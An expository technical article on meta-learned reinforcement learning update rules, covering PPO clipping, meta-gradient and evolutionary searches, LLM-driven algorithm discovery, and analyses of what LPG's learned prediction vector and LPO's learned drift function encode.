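# Interpreting meta-learned reinforcement learning update rules and discovered loss functions

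## What a learned update rule is, and what it would mean to explain one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and changes over time to collect more. An update rule is the procedure that turns the agent's experience into new values for its parameters, which are usually the weights of a neural network. Researchers designed the standard update rules by hand, using some mathematics, some intuition and a lot of experiment. They have also begun to use computers to search for update rules, and some of the rules found this way train better agents than the hand-designed ones do.

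When people design an update rule by hand, they have a reason for each term in it. A rule found by a search may be a small neural network or a few lines of code written by a language model. The search keeps it because agents trained with it perform well, which doesn't explain why it works.

### Return, value and advantage

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. For example, an agent might start in a room with two doors. Taking the left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Taking the right door gives no reward but leads to a second room, where the only available action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. At first, the policy assigns each door a probability of 0.5.

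The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the left door has a return of 1 and the right door has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends and favours agents that reach their rewards sooner, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

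The value function gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. For the first room, that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4. The advantage of an action, A, is the expected return after taking it minus this value, which is +0.4 for the right door and −0.4 for the left.

A real agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. It could wait for the end of every episode and average the returns. The common alternative is bootstrapping, which moves a prediction towards a target that itself contains a later prediction. The simplest version is temporal-difference learning:

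V(s) ← V(s) + step size × [reward + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s. Suppose both rooms start with an estimate of 0 and the step size is 0.5. On the first trip through the right door, the first room's estimate stays at 0 because the door gives no reward and the next room's estimate is also 0. The second room's estimate then rises to 1, halfway to the reward of 2. On the second trip, the first room's target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its estimate moves to 0.45. The right door still gives no reward, so this increase comes entirely from the second room's higher estimate.

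Algorithms train on a proxy for the true value function, which is never available as a training target (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers normally choose by hand how steeply to discount future rewards and how many steps of real reward to count before relying on a prediction. These choices strongly affect performance, and some of the good ones are odd. For example, a discount factor below 1 often works better even in tasks where distant rewards clearly matter.

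### The policy gradient, and what clipping does

Given estimates of the advantages, the agent still has to change its policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the usual policy gradient update:

θ ← θ + α × average of [A · ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters, α for the step size, and π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes the sampled action more likely. Multiplying this term by the advantage A makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

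In the two-door example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number per door, a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and each door appears equally often in the data. With α = 1, a single update raises the right door's probability from 0.50 to about 0.60 and lowers the left door's to about 0.40.

Experience is expensive, so it is tempting to take many such steps on the same batch. But the advantages describe the old policy, and they go stale as the policy moves. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, works with the probability ratio r, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. It maximises the average of

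min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function forces r into a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

For a positive advantage, such as the right door's +0.4, the expression grows with r until r reaches 1.2, then stays flat at 0.48. A flat objective has no gradient, so the sample stops pushing the probability up. For the left door's advantage of −0.4, the expression grows as r falls to 0.8, then stays flat at −0.32. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided. If an update has wrongly lowered the right door's ratio to 0.5, the minimum is the unclipped 0.2 rather than the clipped 0.32, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

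The ratio r can still leave the band despite clipping. After the first update in the example, the ratios are about 1.197 and 0.803, just inside the band, so both gradients are still nonzero. The gradients vanish only after a second step on the same data, which raises the probability of the right door to about 0.69, a ratio of 1.37. OpenAI's documentation page, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, warns of such overshooting, and the accompanying code stops updating early when the new policy has drifted too far on average. PPO remains a reference point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same clipped objective as background.

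### The inner loop and the outer loop

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the update rule fixed and looks for a policy. Meta-learning optimises the rule itself, based on how well agents perform when they learn with it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new agent uses a candidate rule to learn in an environment for a whole lifetime, which can span many episodes. The outer loop measures how well such agents did and changes the rule, and the inner loop then starts again with the changed rule.

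Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the goal as a search for the rule parameters η that maximise

E[ G(θ_N) ], where the rule η produces the sequence θ_0 → θ_1 → … → θ_N

G is the agent's expected return at the end of its lifetime, and the average is over environments and random starting agents. The agent's parameters θ last for one lifetime. The search optimizes the rule's parameters η, which carry over from one lifetime to the next.

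Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks of learning an update rule. The outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training because each trial is a whole course of learning. The rule also adapts to the environments used in the search, so it may do worse in others. Learning the rule still involves human design, since people choose the training environments and the form the rule can take.

### Three ways to search

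Meta-gradients exploit the fact that most update rules are differentiable. The agent's parameters after an update are then a smooth function of the rule, and the chain rule gives the effect of the rule on performance J:

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ · dθ′/dη

Suppose the rule in the two-door example has one adjustable number, the step size α. If p is the probability of the right door after one update, the agent's expected return is 1 + 0.8p. Differentiating this return with respect to α, back through the update, gives 0.8 × 0.4 × p(1 − p), or about 0.077 at α = 1. Because the derivative is positive, a slightly larger step size would have produced a higher expected return, so the outer loop raises α a little.

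Xu and colleagues used this method to adjust the discount factor and a bootstrapping parameter while agents learned 57 Atari games. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the whole prediction target with the output of a network. In the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) of Oh and colleagues, a network outputs the targets for both the policy and the predictions.

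*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) explains that a change in the rule affects every later update, so an exact calculation of its effect has to run back through the agent's entire lifetime. That takes too much memory, so Oh and colleagues cut the calculation off after a limited number of updates. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that such truncation biases the result. For instance, a rule that sacrifices early reward for exploration can look bad if the resulting gains come after the cutoff.

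Evolution strategies need no derivatives of the agent's updates. The outer loop adds random noise to the rule's parameters, trains an agent under each noisy version, and shifts the parameters towards the noise that went with high scores. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimator, which in the present notation is

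gradient ≈ (1/nσ) × Σ F(η + σu_i)·u_i

Each u_i is a vector of standard normal noise, σ sets the size of the perturbation, n is the number of trials, and F is the score, here the return of the fully trained agent. Salimans and colleagues draw the noise in mirrored pairs, u and −u, to reduce the variance. In the example, with σ = 0.1 and the pair +1 and −1, training uses step sizes of 1.1 and 0.9 and gives agents with expected returns of 1.4866 and 1.4712. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 0.077, the same value as the chain rule gave.

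The estimator computes the gradient of a slightly blurred version of F. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) uses it to train the penalty network of Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), partly because it has no truncation bias. However, every term in the sum needs a complete training run. Salimans and colleagues also note that the estimator resembles finite differences in random directions, a technique that generally scales badly as the number of parameters grows, though the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters.

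The third search uses a language model to write candidate rules as code. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 several known loss functions and their scores and asked for a new one. If the code failed a unit test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, the researchers trained a model with the new loss, scored it on a dialogue benchmark, and added the result to the prompt for the next round. After about 100 proposals, they had the loss they named DiscoPOP. Goldie and colleagues observe that such searches typically test tens of candidates, whereas an earlier evolutionary search over programs tested 30,000 in a single run. They also found in their own experiments that the language model needs a good existing algorithm to start from.

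By 2026, searches of this kind covered much more than loss functions. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves complete update rules and forbids the standard mechanisms, to push the search towards unfamiliar ones. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) has language-model agents look for algorithms that train language models. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite five components of working reinforcement learning programs, and improved on the starting program in all 26 task-algorithm pairings they tried. Evaluation was the bottleneck. Fully training 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, so they gave every candidate a short run, gave the promising ones longer runs, and fully trained only five finalists. This reduced the total to about 87 GPU-hours.

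### The rule is not the agent

Most research on interpreting neural networks asks what a trained agent or model has learned about its task, such as whether a maze-solving network represents the exit. An update rule such as LPG raises a different question, because LPG never receives the agent's observations. It takes in only rewards, episode endings, the discount factor, the probability of the action taken and the agent's own predictions, so the same LPG can train a lookup table in a grid world or a deep network on an Atari game without holding any facts about either. If LPG has learned anything worth explaining, it is how to turn experience into changes to the agent.

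An update rule cannot always be separated from the agent it trains. Some meta-learning systems use one recurrent network that adapts through its memory as it acts, and Beck and colleagues note that the learning procedure and the policy can then form a single object. Even when the rule and the agent are separate, the rule can determine what the agent's outputs mean. In LPG, the agent outputs predictions, but the rule determines what the agent trains them to predict, and so what they represent (their prediction semantics). Measurements on an agent can therefore be evidence about the rule, provided that they hold across agents and environments.

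### Four grades of explanation

Researchers in this area have used "understanding" a rule to describe results of very different strength, which can be sorted into four grades.

Grade 1 is a description of the rule's shape, meaning its output for each input. For example, the derivative of PPO's objective with respect to r is zero where A is positive and r is above 1 + ε, and where A is negative and r is below 1 − ε. Everywhere else it equals A. This can be drawn as a map with r on one axis and A on the other, and Lu, Kuba and colleagues drew such maps for LPO. A rule that consists of readable code takes almost no extra work to describe at this grade. The map does not show which of its features matter, or which regions agents visit during training. LPO's map, for example, has spikes near r = 1 that LPO's discoverers suspect are artifacts of the network, and adding them to a simplified version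 of the rule did not improve performance.

At grade 2, researchers show that a learned quantity carries information about a known one. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to compute the true values of states from LPG's prediction vectors, and it largely succeeded. This shows that the vectors contain information about the values, but not whether the rule uses it or how much of the computation the extra network did. If a vector merely identified the state, the network could memorise each state's value, so it matters that Oh and colleagues tested theirs on grid worlds it had not seen.

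Grade 3 replaces the rule with a formula that performs as well, as Lu, Kuba and colleagues did for LPO with two lines of mathematics. The test is demanding because a formula that left out something essential should do worse. But an equal score does not show that the formula works the same way as the rule. In the original PPO experiments, clipping with ε = 0.1 scored 0.76, and a different mechanism, a penalty on the statistical divergence between the old and new policies, scored 0.74. It is also hard to establish equal performance with few runs. Li and colleagues trained agents with the same program on a simulated robot-arm task, and three random seeds gave returns of 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9.

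For grade 4, researchers use their account of the rule to predict what will happen when they change part of it, and then make the change. Schulman and colleagues' experiments with PPO, a human-designed rule, provide an example. If clipping matters because it restrains the policy, removing it should do serious damage, and replacing it with another restraint should repair most of that damage. Both predictions held on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty, the average fell to −0.39, pulled below zero by a very poor result on one task. The various divergence penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.74.

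Even so, an intervention shows what a part does only in the setting tested. The same change can have opposite effects in two algorithms: Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavier reuse of data helped PPO and hurt plain policy gradients. It also matters whether researchers change the finished rule or the search that produces it. Oh and colleagues found that removing any of several ingredients of their method hurt performance, but they reran the whole search after each removal. Their experiments therefore show what the search needs to find a good rule, but little about how the finished rule works.

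A case from Li and colleagues has the same limitation. Their search had gained only 1.4% on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They read the winning program and saw that three of its components had not changed and that it still used a plain squared-error loss for its value estimates, which almost every other winner had dropped. They concluded that the search had stalled, restarted it from a stronger program, and gained 27.3% over that program. This result supports their diagnosis of the search, but it does not show that the squared-error loss was holding the agent back, because the restart also changed the rest of the starting program. To show that, they would have had to change only the loss.

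## Learned Policy Gradient: what the learned prediction vector encodes

By 2020 several groups had used a search to find rules for updating an agent's policy. According to Oh and colleagues, all of these rules still relied on ordinary value functions. LPG, which this DeepMind team published that year, doesn't use them. Its search found what an agent should predict and, at the same time, how to use the predictions to improve the policy. Because no person had decided what the predictions stand for, the team then had to work out what its agents were predicting. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL later applied the same idea at a much larger scale.

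### How the rule works

In each state s, an agent trained with LPG outputs a policy, π(a|s), and a vector, y(s). The vector contains 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so it has the form of a probability distribution over 30 categories. Oh and colleagues took this form partly from distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent predicts how likely each range of returns is instead of only the average return, but the categories in LPG have no labels.

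LPG itself is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step of a sequence to the next. The agent acts for 20 steps, and LPG then goes through those steps from the last to the first. At each step t its input is

[ r_t, d_t, γ, π(a_t|s_t), y(s_t), y(s_{t+1}) ]

where r_t is the reward, d_t marks whether the episode ended, and π(a_t|s_t) is the probability of the action that the agent took. Because of the backward order, LPG's memory at any step can already hold a summary of what came afterwards, much as a discounted return does. The memory resets wherever an episode ends. In preliminary experiments this improved transfer to new environments, since it made it harder for LPG to exploit the patterns of a particular one.

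A small network reduces each prediction vector to a single number before passing it to the LSTM, so the LSTM gets six numbers per step. This detail is in an appendix, but it affects how much one can conclude from the analyses of y.

For each step LPG outputs a number π̂, the target for the policy, and a vector ŷ, the target for the prediction. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

Δθ ∝ average of [ ∇ log π(a|s) · π̂ − α_y · ∇ KL( y(s) ‖ ŷ ) ]

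The first term is the policy gradient with π̂ in place of the advantage A. In the two-door example, a rule that output +0.4 for the right door and −0.4 for the left would change the policy exactly as the ordinary policy gradient does. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of y_i · log(y_i/ŷ_i) over the 30 entries. It is zero when the two vectors are equal, so this term pulls the agent's prediction towards the target, and α_y sets how strongly.

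The form of LPG's update limits which algorithms a search can find. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), Jackson, Jiang and colleagues published the first complete open-source version of LPG. They note that the update can represent advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that trains a policy and a value function together. The update cannot represent PPO, because it has no counterpart to clipping or to repeated passes over the same batch.

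Changing the predictions y affects behaviour only once π̂ starts to depend on them. Meta-training favours this dependence because each update covers only 20 steps, while most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000. Suppose an action at step 1 earns a reward at step 100. That reward falls outside the first segment, so information about it can reach π̂ only through the predictions, and only if earlier updates have already carried it back to the states around step 20. An LPG that did not learn some form of this bootstrapping would do badly on the longer tasks.

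### How the search found it

Oh and colleagues used 15 toy environments, five each of three kinds. In the tabular grid worlds, objects worth +1 or −1 lie at fixed positions and the agent is a lookup table. In the random grid worlds, the objects move between episodes. This creates too many states for a table, so the agent is a neural network. In the delayed chains, the first action determines whether the agent receives +1 or −1 at the end, up to 50 steps later, and some versions add meaningless rewards along the way.

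The meta-gradient, averaged over environments and starting agents, is

Δη ∝ average of [ ∇ log π_θN(a|s) · G + β₀ ∇H(π_θN) + β₁ ∇H(y_θN) − β₂ ∇‖π̂‖² − β₃ ∇‖ŷ‖² ]

All the gradients here are with respect to η, the parameters of LPG, so every term acts on the rule and not directly on any agent. The first term is a meta-level policy gradient, which changes the rule to make the agents it trains more likely to take actions with a high return G. H is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out, so the two entropy terms favour rules whose agents keep some randomness in their actions and avoid overconfident predictions. The last two terms keep the targets small. The search computed the gradient after every five agent updates, with 960 lifetimes running in parallel and about 10 billion steps of experience in total.

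The search also used two aids that LPG itself did not. One learning rate does not suit all 15 environments, so a simple trial-and-error procedure chose the learning rate and α_y for each lifetime according to what had worked best in that environment. The formula above uses the plain return G, but the actual calculation used A2C, with ordinary value functions to reduce the noise. LPG never received those values, but the search used them in finding LPG's substitute for the value function.

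On most of the training environments the finished rule beat A2C, the method that had supplied its own meta-gradient.

### What the vector contains

Oh and colleagues first examined y by plotting it. They took a grid world and an action space that were not used in LPG's training, fixed a near-optimal policy, and let LPG update only y, just as ordinary methods estimate the value of a fixed policy. Some entries of y were large around the positive rewards and faded across the neighbouring cells, as the true values did. One would expect this pattern if LPG carried information about rewards backwards from state to state. However, the plots cover only one grid world and one policy, and a resemblance in some of the 30 entries doesn't show what the others do.

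The second analysis quantified the resemblance. The team generated y vectors for many grid worlds, with LPG's discount factor fixed at 0.995. The decoding network described earlier then estimated the true values from these vectors at discount factors from 0.995 down to 0.9, and the team measured its squared error on 10 held-back grid worlds. For comparison, they trained a second network to estimate the same values from the single value learned at 0.995 by TD(λ), a standard form of temporal-difference learning that blends targets reaching different numbers of steps ahead.

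At a discount factor of 0.995, the values computed from y were almost as accurate as those from TD(λ). At lower discount factors y was clearly better, because TD(λ) gives only one number per state. Suppose one state leads to a reward of 1 at once, and another to a reward of 1.65 after 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.995, both states are worth about 1. At 0.9, the first is still worth 1 and the second less than 0.0001. A network that receives only the value at 0.995 has to give the same answer for both. So y must encode something about when rewards arrive as well as their total, although no one specified that it should.

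The comparison was uneven, since y has 30 numbers and the value at 0.995 is only one. It rules out that y is just that value in another form, but it does not show that y is better than 30 numbers designed by humans, such as ordinary values at 30 discount factors or the predicted distribution of returns that distributional methods use. Oh and colleagues did not run that comparison.

The third analysis tested whether y converges. In tabular settings, the predictions of temporal-difference learning provably converge to the expected return. LPG has no such guarantee, because the search rewarded only the agents' performance, so its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. The team started two predictions from different random values, let LPG update both, and tracked the KL divergence between them. Averaged over 128 grid worlds, the divergence fell until the two predictions were almost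 the same.

This result matters for the other two because if the final y depended on its starting point, what y encodes would have no general answer, and a network trained to decode one agent's vectors would be of little use on another's. The test supports a stable meaning in grid worlds, but it compares only two starting points per world and is not a proof. It also measures only agreement, and two predictions could agree closely while both kept changing. The test does not cover large neural-network agents on tasks such as Atari, where the guarantees for ordinary temporal-difference learning are also weaker.

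### Whether the rule uses what the vector contains

Decoding information from y cannot settle whether LPG uses it. The decoding network had all 30 numbers in y, but the LSTM receives each vector compressed to a single number, which may not preserve what y holds about shorter horizons. Decoding values from that number would have been a more direct test, but Oh and colleagues did not report one.

The bottleneck also suggests a modest explanation for the richness of y. At a discount factor of 0.9, about 88% of the total weight falls on the next 20 steps, the length of a full segment. LPG could therefore compute most of a short-horizon value from the rewards in the segment and write it into ŷ, with little need for bootstrapping. At 0.995, the next 20 steps carry under 10% of the weight, so the later predictions have to supply most of the value, and a single number is enough to represent an ordinary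 value. On this account, LPG bootstraps much as temporal-difference learning does and also stores some extra information. This fits the published results, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to replace the compressed number in a finished LPG with the true value at 0.995, without retraining, and see whether the targets stay the same.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues raised a related doubt, arguing that with inputs limited to rewards, terminations, the discount factor and compressed predictions, y could hardly become anything other than a function of future rewards. LPG would then be closer to rediscovering the value function than to discovering something new. The reviewer suggested checking how far LPG's predictions depart from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

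The published evidence supports the reviewer on the narrow point. Values at several discount factors are still functions of future rewards, and no analysis found anything else in y. In their abstract, Oh and colleagues call the result "its own alternative to the concept of value functions", which is fair if it means a richer prediction of reward but too strong if it means a different kind of quantity. However, y could also reflect how settled the policy is, because the update rule's inputs include the probability of each chosen action.

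The best evidence that the learned predictions matter comes from LPG-V, a variant that learns the policy update as LPG does but has its agents train an ordinary value function with TD(λ). On the training environments, LPG-V did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. Its search was more stable than LPG's and worked even without the regularising terms, but it found a worse rule. Oh and colleagues conclude that learning what to predict is the key to LPG's performance.

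The same reviewer was not convinced, because the team had tuned the architecture and the regularisers around LPG, and a value function might do badly for that reason alone. The team did try LPG-V with and without those aids and kept the best version, which answers part of the objection. But LPG-V differs from LPG in more than having a human-designed target instead of a learned one. It also predicts one number instead of 30 and trains that prediction with a different loss. A variant with a human-designed 30-number prediction would have separated these changes. Without it, the experiment shows that the whole learned prediction system beats TD(λ) in this setting, but not which part of the system is responsible.

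### Ablations and the move to Atari

Oh and colleagues ran ablations that repeated the search without one ingredient at a time, and scored each version by its average normalised return on the 15 training environments. In one version, y was a list of 30 unrestricted numbers trained with a squared error. Others dropped the entropy term for y, dropped the penalties on large targets, or kept the agents' learning rates fixed. Each change tended to make the search very unstable. The unrestricted version is the most relevant to the meaning of y, because it suggests that predictions had to be confined to a fixed range before the search could find a use for them.

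At least one of these findings depends on the choice of environments. Jackson and colleagues trained LPG on a single broad family of grid worlds without the procedure for choosing learning rates, and their search still worked. It took three hours on one GPU, compared with about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU for the original.

LPG's transfer to Atari drew the most attention. LPG had trained only agents in toy environments, most of them lookup tables, before it was used to train deep networks on 57 Atari games. The agents ended above human level on 14 of them. Overall, LPG performed worse than A2C and far worse than the best methods of the time. It beat A2C on Tutankham, but it learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy on Yars' Revenge. The team also used two of the games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the final rule and its settings, so Atari was not entirely unseen.

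LPG's transfer to Atari is indirect evidence about what y encodes. A prediction that was meaningful only in small grids would not have helped on Atari, so whatever LPG trains agents to predict must carry over to some extent. But the team analyzed y only in grid worlds. Nobody checked whether the vectors encode values on Atari, or whether they fail to do so on the games where LPG does badly.

Oh and colleagues also found that LPG did better on Atari when the search used more environments, and that the delayed chains helped most. Jackson and colleagues objected that this finding rested on only three sets of environments, which differed in both number and kind. They ran a cleaner test with random grid worlds and measured transfer to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Using more training levels helped, but so did using better ones, as five hand-made levels from the original work beat 64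 random ones. They then built GROOVE, which keeps LPG's architecture but concentrates the search on levels where an A2C agent outperforms the agent that LPG is training. GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, though both scored below the best hand-designed algorithms.

These results mean that "LPG" refers to a family of rules. The same architecture gives a better or worse rule depending on the levels used in the search, and the meaning of y may change too. Jackson and colleagues compared the rules by their scores but did not decode the predictions, so it is unknown whether GROOVE's agents predict something different or predict the same thing more reliably.

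### A learned target for an ordinary prediction

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, another 2020 DeepMind paper, introduced FRODO, which gives meta-learning less freedom to decide what the agent's predictions mean. The agent predicts one number per state, and a meta-network computes a single target number, G, from a stretch of experience. The agent moves its prediction towards G and uses G minus the prediction as its advantage. FRODO learns within a single lifetime on a single task, so its target can change as the agent improves.

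The test for bootstrapping in FRODO used Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling pellet. FRODO's inner updates used only three steps at a time, and no agent that looks just three steps ahead can play perfectly. Averaged over 10 runs, FRODO's agents did reach perfect play, so the predictions must have carried information from beyond the three steps. This is stronger evidence of bootstrapping than a picture of values spreading over a grid, because it rests on what the agents could do, but it reveals little about the form the bootstrapping took.

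On 57 Atari games, FRODO started slowly but eventually passed the median score of IMPALA, the strong actor-critic method on which it was built. In these experiments, its designers partly prescribed what G should mean by adding a penalty that pushed each target towards the reward plus the discounted next target, as in an ordinary return. LPG's search had no such penalty. A small weight on the penalty made FRODO learn much faster, a large weight hurt, and removing the penalty reduced performance significantly.

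*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* measured the squared distance between its learned target, G, and IMPALA's hand-designed target on eight games. The distance was large in every game except Pong, where the two targets stayed close, and it changed during training in a different pattern for each game. LPG's reviewer had wanted roughly this kind of comparison. But the distance does not show where the targets differ or in which direction, so it cannot explain the higher scores. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review asked for some insight into why the learned update does better, which the published analysis does not provide.

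### The policy target

All three of Oh and colleagues' analyses concern y. They published no account of how the LSTM computes π̂, the number that changes the agent's behaviour. π̂ could be close to an ordinary advantage, which is the rewards in the segment plus a discounted later prediction, minus the current one. It could also depend on the action probability, for instance with weaker targets for actions that are already almost certain. Simple measurements would distinguish these possibilities. One could change a single reward k steps ahead and record how far π̂ moves. If the rule computes a discounted return, the effect should shrink in proportion to γ^k, and it should shrink faster when γ is lower.

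In the Atari experiments, the agent learned the average of π̂ in each state and subtracted it, which improved the results slightly. A true advantage averages to zero over the policy's actions in every state, so subtracting that average would change nothing. The improvement suggests that the average of π̂ was somewhat different from zero on Atari, though errors in the predictions could produce the same effect in a hand-designed method.

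Methods for analysing such a network existed by then. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks that had learned to turn gradients into parameter changes on four small problems. They looked for fixed points, which are memory states that do not change when the incoming gradient is zero. Near a fixed point the network behaves almost linearly, and a matrix describes how each part of the memory fades from step to step, with its eigenvalues giving the fading rates. The learned networks turned out to use momentum, a classical technique in which an optimiser keeps a running total of past gradients that fades at a fixed rate. In some of the networks, the main eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting.

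The same question applies to LPG. A network that sums discounted rewards backwards in time has to multiply its running total by γ at every step, so some part of its memory should decay at that rate, and the rate should change with γ. The analysis would be harder than for the optimisers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, whose only input was the gradient, because LPG has six inputs and its memory resets after at most 20 steps, so it may never come near a fixed point.

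Later work on LPG has mostly studied its effects on agents rather than its internals. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a version that also takes the remaining training time as an input. To see what the change did, they tracked the randomness of the agents' policies and the size of their updates. For LPO, which they modified in the same way, they could plot the objective directly. They mention that y might encode more than value, such as how often the agent visits a state, but they did not test this.

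Goldie and colleagues trained new networks, including one with layers half as wide, to reproduce LPG's outputs on artificial inputs. The copies transferred to MinAtar somewhat better on average than the original, with more uncertainty in the scores, so LPG seems not to need all of its roughly 200,000 parameters. The copies are still neural networks, and Goldie and colleagues rate such rules as almost completely uninterpretable. They did not try to turn LPG into a formula because, by their count, it has 19 inputs per step, or about 380 variables over a 20-step window, which is too many for a search over formulas. They also did not ask a language model for a readable substitute, because they found no starting algorithm in the literature that fits LPG's unlabelled predictions.

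They suggest that such a search might go further if a network first condensed the inputs. LPG already contains a network that does this for the prediction vectors. Starting from its output would leave six numbers per step, or 120 over the window. That is still far more than the method can currently handle. In the same experiments, the search for formulas struggled with a simple learned optimiser that had only eight inputs.

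## The learned drift function and the formula drawn from it

LPG's many inputs and its memory make it hard to interpret. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu and colleagues searched only for the penalty that keeps the new policy near the old one. They kept the rest of PPO, including its ordinary value functions and advantages. The result is Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). Its penalty depends only on the probability ratio r and the advantage A, so the whole learned function can be plotted in one figure.

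### Mirror Learning

The search needed a space of penalties in which every candidate gives a sound algorithm. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) had already described one in *Mirror Learning*. They started from the puzzle of why PPO works well even though later studies found that it often exceeds the limits of the trust-region methods its designers drew on, which restrict how far each update can move the policy.

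In Mirror Learning, each update picks the policy π that maximises

average over states of [ expected A(s, a) when π chooses a − D(π|s) ]

Here A is the advantage under the old policy. D is the drift function, which penalises π for differing from the old policy in state s. The general version can also confine π to a neighbourhood of the old policy and weight the states differently in the two terms.

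A valid drift function D must never be negative and must equal zero when π is the old policy, and its gradient must also be zero at that point. Kuba and colleagues proved that, for any such D, the agent's expected return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best return possible.

The first condition produces the steady improvement. If the agent keeps its old policy, both terms are zero, because the advantages average to zero and there is no drift. The best available policy must therefore score at least zero, so its average advantage must be at least as large as its drift D, which is never negative. The second condition keeps the agent from getting stuck at a policy that is not optimal. Some small change to such a policy raises the average advantage in proportion to the size of the change, and a penalty that starts out flat subtracts less than this gain if the change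 is small enough. A penalty of 2·|r − 1| would break this condition. Suppose the two doors in the earlier example have advantages of +1 and −1. Raising the right door's ratio to 1 + x would then add x to the average advantage and 2x to the average penalty, so the agent would keep choosing between the doors at random forever.

PPO fits the framework exactly. Its clipped objective equals r·A minus the penalty

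max( 0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)]·A )

averaged over the actions that the old policy took. With ε = 0.2, A = 1 and r = 1.5, r·A is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.3. That leaves 1.2, the level at which the clipped objective goes flat. The penalty is zero throughout the band around r = 1, so it meets both conditions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes an exact update, with true advantages and a complete maximisation over policies. A real agent estimates the advantages from a batch and takes a few gradient steps on the weights of a neural network, and the theorem does not cover these approximations. *SeeUPO* (2026), which uses Mirror Learning to analyse the training of language-model agents, also points out that the framework assumes accurate value or advantage estimates. Lu and colleagues note that taking only a few gradient steps also confines the policy, whatever form the penalty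 takes. If an implementation takes N steps with learning rate α and caps the length of each gradient at c, the parameters can move at most N·α·c.

The guarantee does not rank drift functions either. A penalty that is zero everywhere is valid and turns the update into classical policy iteration. Kuba and colleagues tested four drift functions, including zero, on three toy tasks with one random seed each, and the choice made little difference to the learning curves. If one valid drift function trains better agents than another, the reason must be how fast the agents learn or factors the theorem does not account for, such as limited data, errors in the advantage estimates and exploration.

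PPO's designers also tried a penalty on the divergence between the policies, and kept rescaling its weight during training. Kuba and colleagues say this version failed because the rescaling makes the penalty discontinuous, and therefore invalid under their theory. But "failed" is too strong, since the divergence penalties in the original experiments scored only somewhat below the best clipping.

### The network and its search

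LPO's drift function averages the output of a small network, f(r, A), over the actions that the old policy took. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and receives eight inputs:

(1−r), (1−r)², (1−r)A, (1−r)²A, log r, (log r)², A·log r, A·(log r)²

All eight inputs are zero at r = 1. Lu and colleagues removed the bias terms, the constants normally added in each network layer, so zero inputs give a zero output. The last step subtracts a millionth and replaces any negative result with zero, so the penalty is never negative and is flat in at least a tiny interval around r = 1. Every network of this form is therefore a valid drift function, whatever its weights.

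Just before that last step, the network's output is added to PPO's own penalty, so the search begins close to PPO. Starting there gave better results. It also tested whether a better penalty existed, since if none did, the network would only have had to learn to output zero.

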